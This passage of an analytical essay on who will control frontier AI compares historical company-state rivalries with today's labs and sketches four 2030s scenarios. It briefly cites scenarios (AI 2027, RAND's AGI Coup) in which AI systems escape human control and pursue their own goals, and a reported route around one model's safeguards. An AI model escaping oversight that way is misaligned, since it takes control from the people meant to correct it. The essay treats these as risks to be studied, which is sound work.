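These cases give little support to the idea that friction comes from a clash between different systems of control. Friction was highest between two trading nations that both had chartered companies, and between two governments that both had state weapons programmes.

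The capability explanation does better but is incomplete. The United States did not treat Britain's 1952 nuclear test as a threat. Washington encourages its allies to buy from Ericsson and Nokia, which sell the same kind of equipment as Huawei. England and the Dutch Republic became close allies after 1688, as *Competing navies* points out, although both still had their East India Companies. A powerful technology seems to cause serious friction when a distrusted state might be able to use it. In Huawei's case, private ownership did little to remove that distrust.

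Control had more influence on how disputes started and ended. Company officials could draw their governments into disputes, and a government that owned a company could lose money if another country seized the company's property. State control let Khrushchev end a dispute by withdrawing his missiles, whereas James I had no power to withdraw a Dutch governor's verdict.

Rivalry also influenced who held control. Phillips and Sharman argue that states displaced the companies because sharper rivalry raised the companies' military costs while European states became more capable of ruling overseas themselves. The British government bought a stake in an oil company to supply its navy shortly before the First World War, and the US government built the atomic bomb during the Second. If rivalry causes governments to take control, the two will appear together even where government control does not make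 the rivalry worse.

### What four cases can prove

Four cases are far too few to separate these causes. The two company-run cases are the East India Companies, one of the most violent of the four, and Huawei, the mildest. Even if both had reached higher steps than the other two cases, chance alone would produce that pattern one time in six.

These cases are also a biased sample. Each is famous because something went wrong, and they leave out the thousands of companies that expanded abroad without a diplomatic incident. The political scientist Barbara Geddes warned in 1990 that choosing cases by their outcome can make the wrong cause look important. Iran was not a great power, so its dispute with Britain is weak evidence of how two nuclear-armed states would behave.

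Comparisons within a case are more reliable because fewer other factors differ. Ownership was the same in both Iranian disputes, but the outcomes differed, and Washington treated Huawei more harshly than the partly state-owned ZTE. Both comparisons suggest that ownership matters less than politics and capability, though neither isolates the effect of ownership. By 1951 Iran's government had changed and the Cold War had begun, and ZTE had admitted to breaking sanctions.

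### Where AI differs

News of Amboyna took more than a year to reach London, so ministers never had to decide within hours whether to retaliate, as they might after an AI agent's intrusion. Slow communication also made the companies' officials independent. Colley quotes one Dutch official who wrote, "But we do things here as we best understand and decide them." AI agents can become independent because they act so fast that they may take thousands of actions before a manager reads the first log.

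Model weights are much easier to copy than an oilfield or a stock of plutonium. When Iran took over the wells, Britain lost them, but a government that seized a lab's weights would leave every other copy working. Cloves may be a closer comparison. The Dutch forced islanders to uproot trees that threatened their prices, but the monopoly broke down after the French smuggled out seedlings around 1770. Copying also makes ownership less important. Britain bought a majority of an oil company to secure its fuel. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government can secure a model with a copy of its weights, though the copy would become outdated, unlike the oil.

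Frontier AI began as a commercial product with customers around the world, and in this respect it is more like the East India trade than like nuclear weapons, which began as secret state projects. Chesterman compares today's technology companies with the English East India Company, but accepts that they may lack its economic or military power. Colley suggests that a modern company-state would not need an army, only technology that could subvert other people's weapons. She had Huawei in mind, but a lab whose model finds large numbers of software flaws fits the description better.

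The English company eventually lost its independence. By 1800 it had a larger army than England's, and its directors had begun to claim that its authority was its own by right, not granted by the crown. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), which draws on records of 16,740 company meetings, argues that this claim helped provoke the state into asserting control. Parliament increased its oversight in 1773, when the company needed a bailout, and the crown took over its rule in India in 1858. By then the British state could govern India itself. The US government can restrict a frontier lab within hours but has not yet shown that it could build the lab's next model.

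## How control of AI could develop in the 2030s

Control of frontier AI could develop in four ways in the 2030s. American companies might keep control of their AI while the Chinese government directs Chinese companies, or the US government might begin directing American companies too. Both governments might instead run centralized AI projects, or companies might become too powerful for either government to direct. The outcome depends largely on how soon AI surpasses human experts.

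### How the pace of AI changes the picture

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. The two forecasts are about slightly different things, since AI could match experts for years before it replaced most workers, but they imply very different versions of the 2030s. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus give June 2028 as the median date for "weakly general" AI, a much lower standard that a system could meet by passing a fixed set of tests.

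If Patel is right, Trump and his successor will have to use roughly the powers the president has now, mostly voluntary agreements and export law, to decide who controls the strongest AI. By 2030 AI could be doing most of the research that produces the next model. Whoever directed the training at that point would be very hard to dislodge, so control might be settled before the 2030s begin.

If Erdil is right, three American presidential elections and probably a change of leader in China will come first. Disputes would mostly concern chips, minerals, licences and market access. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) argues that only the United States and China are racing for first place. Other countries need models that are good enough, and open models have repeatedly come close to the frontier within months. The slower the frontier moves, the less a country loses by relying on them. *Advanced AI*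 (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) goes further and includes a plateau in AI's abilities among its five scenarios.

A slower pace is not necessarily safer. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that differ on whether the greatest risk comes from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the fast race itself. Governments would spend much of the 2030s guessing how close a rival was to AGI if Erdil's timing is right. Patel's timing would leave them less time to misjudge a rival, but also less time to correct a mistake.

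### What would push a government to take full control

The essay on nationalisation in The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington to take full control of its labs, and five that could push Beijing to do the same. Most of these have already happened, at least in part.

| Government | Trigger | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | A model crosses a recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning | Yes. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release because of its hacking ability |
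| Washington | Officials learn too late about a training run, a jump in ability or a release, or cannot evaluate it themselves | Partly. Officials reportedly learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards from Amazon's cloud business |
| Washington | The armed forces come to depend on frontier models | Yes. Military planners used Claude to help choose targets in Iran |
| Washington | China makes a breakthrough, exploits a major offshore computing loophole or pairs frontier models with its military | Partly. The November chip rule was a response to an offshore loophole |
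| Beijing | A lab becomes indispensable and resists guidance on military, security or social matters | No public sign |
| Beijing | A model causes a major safety or political incident | No public case in China |
| Beijing | A crisis over Taiwan, a military confrontation or sanctions threaten the country's access to AI | Partly. Sanctions have tightened without a military crisis |
| Beijing | American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on firms whose interests differ from the state's | Partly. The state security minister named Mythos as a threat, but no leading founder has openly defied the state |
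| Beijing | Labs use offshore computing or foreign capital in ways Beijing finds unacceptable | Partly. Beijing reversed the Manus sale but has tolerated a lot of offshore computing |

Washington has not taken over a lab, even though two of the essay's four triggers for a takeover have happened and the other two have partly happened. The essay does not predict a quick takeover. Officials would start by asking for reports and tests, then attach conditions to training and release, and then draw labs into classified work and give them priority for chips and power. They would formally take over a lab only if these steps failed or a crisis struck.

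In 2026 these stages overlapped. According to Späth, the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, which ran on Claude and Palantir software, helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February. At that time the government had no agreed way to review a model before release. By July the Pentagon had replaced most of Claude with rival models, so the armed forces seem to depend more on frontier models in general than on any single lab. Officials therefore have less reason to seize a lab, as long as several compete to supply them.

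A takeover would also raise difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution, but a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence.

Beijing has less to gain from a formal takeover because it can already get most of what it wants without one. The essay predicts that Beijing would begin with tighter licences, more party involvement inside labs, compulsory government access and control over who gets computing power, and would take over a firm only if it was both essential and unmanageable.

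### What forecasters expect

The most careful forecast comes from a 2025 workshop described in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI able to speed up research on algorithms tenfold. A project counted as government-led only if officials both decided when to start and stop training and acquired the finished model, so strong regulation of a private lab did not count.

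The participants' average was 34%, assuming that such AI first appears in the United States by 2035. The forecasters were at 28% and the policy experts at 40%, and the average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%. The 34% breaks down as follows:

- a government-led consortium of labs, 14%
- a single private contractor, 9%
- a government laboratory, 4%
- nationalisation of a company halfway through the work, 4%
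- legal compulsion of a company, 3%

About two-thirds of the probability is therefore on arrangements in which private firms still do the work under government direction. Outright nationalisation has a small share of the probability. The full workshop report also shows how much the estimate depends on which past projects are used for comparison. The government led 78% of the past American megaprojects in its dataset but only 23% of past AI developments. Participants' estimates barely changed after discussion.

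Prediction markets give higher figures, though on different questions. On 18 March 2026, traders on Kalshi, a real-money market, gave a 37% chance that the US government would take operational control of a private AI company or project before 2030 (PredictMarketCap, 2026). A later snapshot from Octagon AI showed 40%, but only 419 contracts had changed hands. The price had fallen nine points on 16 April and recovered two days later, with no obvious cause.

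CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* reports that 39 forecasters on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 65% chance that a top American lab would be nationalised by 2030. The forecast dates from mid-June 2026, just after the government forced Fable 5 offline. Another Manifold market, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, lists a 78% chance of soft nationalisation and a 47% chance of hard nationalisation for at least one frontier company by January 2030, but these prices are undated.

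The workshop is probably the best guide to what form control would take, because it defined its terms and required participants to consider past cases. The Manifold figures deserve the least weight. None of these forecasts covers China.

Events can also overtake forecasts quickly. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* included a question on how likely a major government was to restrict the release of an AI model. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, and two days later the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

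### American firms stay in charge while Beijing steers

This path is closest to the present. It would follow if AI improved steadily and no accident was bad enough to make Congress act. The White House accord would stay voluntary, and the Senate bill on unsafe releases would fail or pass in a weak form. Beijing would finish its export rules but grant most licences automatically. Chinese labs would keep publishing cheap models that were not far behind the American ones.

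Disputes over access would grow the most, because the labs and Washington could each still cut off foreign customers. No American president could promise Beijing much about what the labs would do. Friction would most likely take the form of economic restrictions, with theft of model weights continuing in the background.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight scenarios chosen for their impact, not their likelihood. The RAND study drew on 26 interviews. In one scenario, called Cold War 2, AI stays so expensive that only large firms and states can build it. The United States and China reach rough parity, try to deny each other research and resources, and compete to lock other countries into their own systems. In a more hopeful scenario, American firms develop AI commercially while allies help the United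 States restrict chips. This scenario assumes that defences keep pace with attacks, so no government feels forced to take control.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes two possible worlds in 2035, and neither involves a government takeover of a lab. In "Winning", the United States and its allies pool their markets, keep untrusted suppliers out of critical networks, and agree among themselves to restrict the release of the most capable models. If China withholds vital materials, a punitive tariff takes effect automatically. In "Game Over", American pressure drives allies away, and they spend heavily on separate national systems too small to be efficient. China sells much of the world 6G networks with its AI built in, and by 2035 it can make the most advanced chip-printing machines itself, while deniable attacks on infrastructure become frequent.

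Private firms run the American labs in both of these worlds, so on this account alliances and supply chains matter more than who controls the labs. The exercise was partly designed to show this, since it is about supply chains, but the dependence it describes is real. Rhodium Group cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that replacing the Chinese parts in one version of Tesla's humanoid robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. A country can restrict such parts regardless of progress in frontier AI, so disputes of this kind would dominate if AI advanced slowly.

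### Washington learns to steer

A few more episodes like the Fable 5 shutdown could bring this about, because each would lead officials, labs and cloud companies to ask for clearer rules. Congress might then give the government a veto over releases, with a right of appeal, and the auditors that the labs promised to hire might end up reporting to an agency. Washington could also take shares in a lab that give it special rights. By the early 2030s, both governments might have the power to block a release while leaving research to company managers.

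The Cairo Review adds that cloud companies may in effect become regulators, because they host the models and can see how customers use them. Control would then be split among labs, cloud companies and the government. Something similar could happen in China with the state-owned telecoms companies that have invested in labs.

Greater state control of American labs would make agreements easier, since a president could order a lab to respect a limit. It would also be the best test of whether the contrast between state and company control causes friction, because the two systems would be growing more alike.

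Attribution would probably get worse, however, because officials would share the blame for any model they had approved. Foreign customers might also trust American models less if each release needed political approval, and The Cairo Review expects this to make Chinese open-weight models more attractive. Economic restriction would still be the most likely form of friction, because a common system of control would not remove the motive for chip controls, though the two governments would be better able to settle their disputes.

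RAND's Corked Bottle scenario illustrates how an agreement to limit AI could fail. After an AI accident damages infrastructure, the United States and China sign a treaty that limits development and allows monitoring of data centres. Both then secretly continue the work because each suspects the other of doing so.

This path seems the most likely of the four if AI advances at a moderate pace. Washington has already moved some way along it without a new law, and it would not need to buy or run anything.

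### Both governments run central projects

Washington would probably centralise AI development only after a shock, such as learning that a Chinese lab had automated its own research or that spies had taken the weights of an American model. Officials would then bring the leading labs into a consortium, the form the workshop thought most likely. Beijing might centralise because it has too few advanced chips to spread among many competing labs.

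In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, China centralises its AI development first. It gathers its best researchers and much of its computing power into one protected zone, and its spies steal a model from an American lab. That lab stays private, but by late 2027 a joint committee of government officials and company executives oversees it. In one ending the committee keeps racing and loses control of the AI, while in the other it slows down and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

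The scenario dated China's centralisation to 2026, but this has not happened. In late 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and moved his dates back to roughly 2030. That gives governments more time to prepare, but the scenario still assumes that the leading American company will accept officials as partners. Anthropic's lawsuits show that this is not certain.

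Two RAND scenarios describe what a central project might lead to. In The New '90s, Washington takes direct control because AI helps attackers more than defenders. America's rivals fall more than a year behind, and the United States decides who gets the technology. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China sees the American lead growing and its own economy being strangled, and takes radical action, perhaps by threatening Taiwan. Both scenarios begin with a clear American lead and differ mainly in whether Beijing accepts it. Pavel and colleagues point out that China's view of AGI's value could matter more than what AGI can do.

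On this path, most of the confusion about who ordered what would disappear, because each government would be responsible for everything its project did. The danger would come from secrecy and fear of losing, as in the racing model. Allies would depend on whatever access the project's government chose to give them. Covert action is the most likely form of friction, since each side would want to know what the other had built and perhaps to slow its progress. Military threats are also more likely on this path than on the others, especially if a crisis over Taiwan happened at the same time.

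### Firms outgrow both states

Companies could also gain power faster than governments can learn to direct them. In that case, their AI would do much of their research, and ministries and armies would rely on it too heavily to risk losing access. Nine forecasters on Metaculus gave a 70% chance that the top two labs' combined annualized revenue will exceed $1 trillion in 2030. That is a tiny sample, but it suggests that revenue on this scale is no longer far-fetched.

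Segal thinks firms could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or content rules. Firms that achieved superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or use political influence to seize power. CFR, his think tank, surveyed 350 experts and found that many fear the labs will gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies joined world leaders at the G7 summit to discuss AI governance.

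RAND describes two versions of this future. In The Wild Frontier, AI becomes cheap, so companies, criminals and small states can all build or copy it, and governments exhaust themselves trying to respond. In The AGI Coup, a few rich companies dominate, but they do not win either, because their hurried work produces AI systems that escape control and pursue their own goals.

Companies outgrowing state control in both countries is probably the least likely path, since the Fable 5 and Manus cases showed how much power each state still has over them. It seems more likely that American firms would outgrow Washington's control while Chinese firms stayed under the party's, which would be an extreme version of the present. Both states could lose control if powerful models became cheap enough for anyone to train.

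Incidents would be harder to attribute than on any other path, and an agreement between governments would achieve little unless the companies joined it. The two governments would, however, share an interest in restraining firms that neither could control. Friction would most likely take the form of accusations, because incidents would be frequent and no one could reliably show who was responsible. An accusation made during a military crisis could still lead to a much more serious conflict.

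### Forces outside AI

The new American president who takes office in January 2029 could make the voluntary accord binding or drop it, as Trump dropped Biden's AI order. The more the government's role in AI rests on executive orders alone, the more easily an election could reverse it.

China may change leaders in the 2030s. Xi Jinping will be 79 when the Communist Party holds its congress in 2032, and he has no obvious successor. Rivals for the leadership might see influence over a strong AI lab as useful, and a new leader who felt insecure might control AI founders more tightly. A weaker leader might also find it harder to sign or keep an agreement with Washington. This is speculative, because outsiders know very little about how the party would manage a succession.

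Rhodium Group considers the risk of serious pressure on Taiwan short of war to be elevated during Trump's presidency. If Beijing gained more say over the island's exports of advanced chips, it could restrict supplies to American AI labs. Companies would hurry to build factories elsewhere, but that takes years. A crisis over Taiwan would therefore give Washington its strongest reason to start a central AI project while making the chips for it scarce.

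According to Rhodium Group, a fall in AI investment could help China by giving it time to catch up and prepare its own systems for sale abroad. It could also bring American labs under state control. Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors reject them. But the workshop participants thought tight budgets made a large appropriation for AI difficult, so a crash might only slow the American labs down. The Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot already have state investors who might keep funding them for strategic reasons.

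### Signs to watch

A government stake in a lab or another voluntary accord would fit several paths, so neither would help much in telling them apart. The table lists developments that would point mainly to one path and be fairly visible from outside.

| Path | In the United States | In China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms stay in charge while Beijing steers | Labs miss the accord's deadlines without penalty, and Congress passes no power to block releases | Regulators keep granting open-weight licences automatically, and founders keep their votes after a share listing | Allies buy from both countries, while restrictions on chips and minerals multiply |
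| Washington learns to steer | Officials block a release under a new law, and a court hears the appeal | Regulators delay a major open-weight release, or start testing models that labs use only internally | The two governments notify each other before releasing models with strong hacking abilities |
| Both governments run central projects | Congress funds a single project, rival labs pool their chips, and senior researchers stop publishing | Leading labs merge teams and chips, and open releases stop | Allies lose access to the best models, and governments begin to defend data centres against attack |
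| Firms outgrow both states | A lab ignores a lawful order, and officials back down because they cannot replace its model | A leading lab moves its team abroad or publishes weights without a licence, and the state cannot punish it | Labs negotiate directly with foreign governments over security, or become parties to international agreements |
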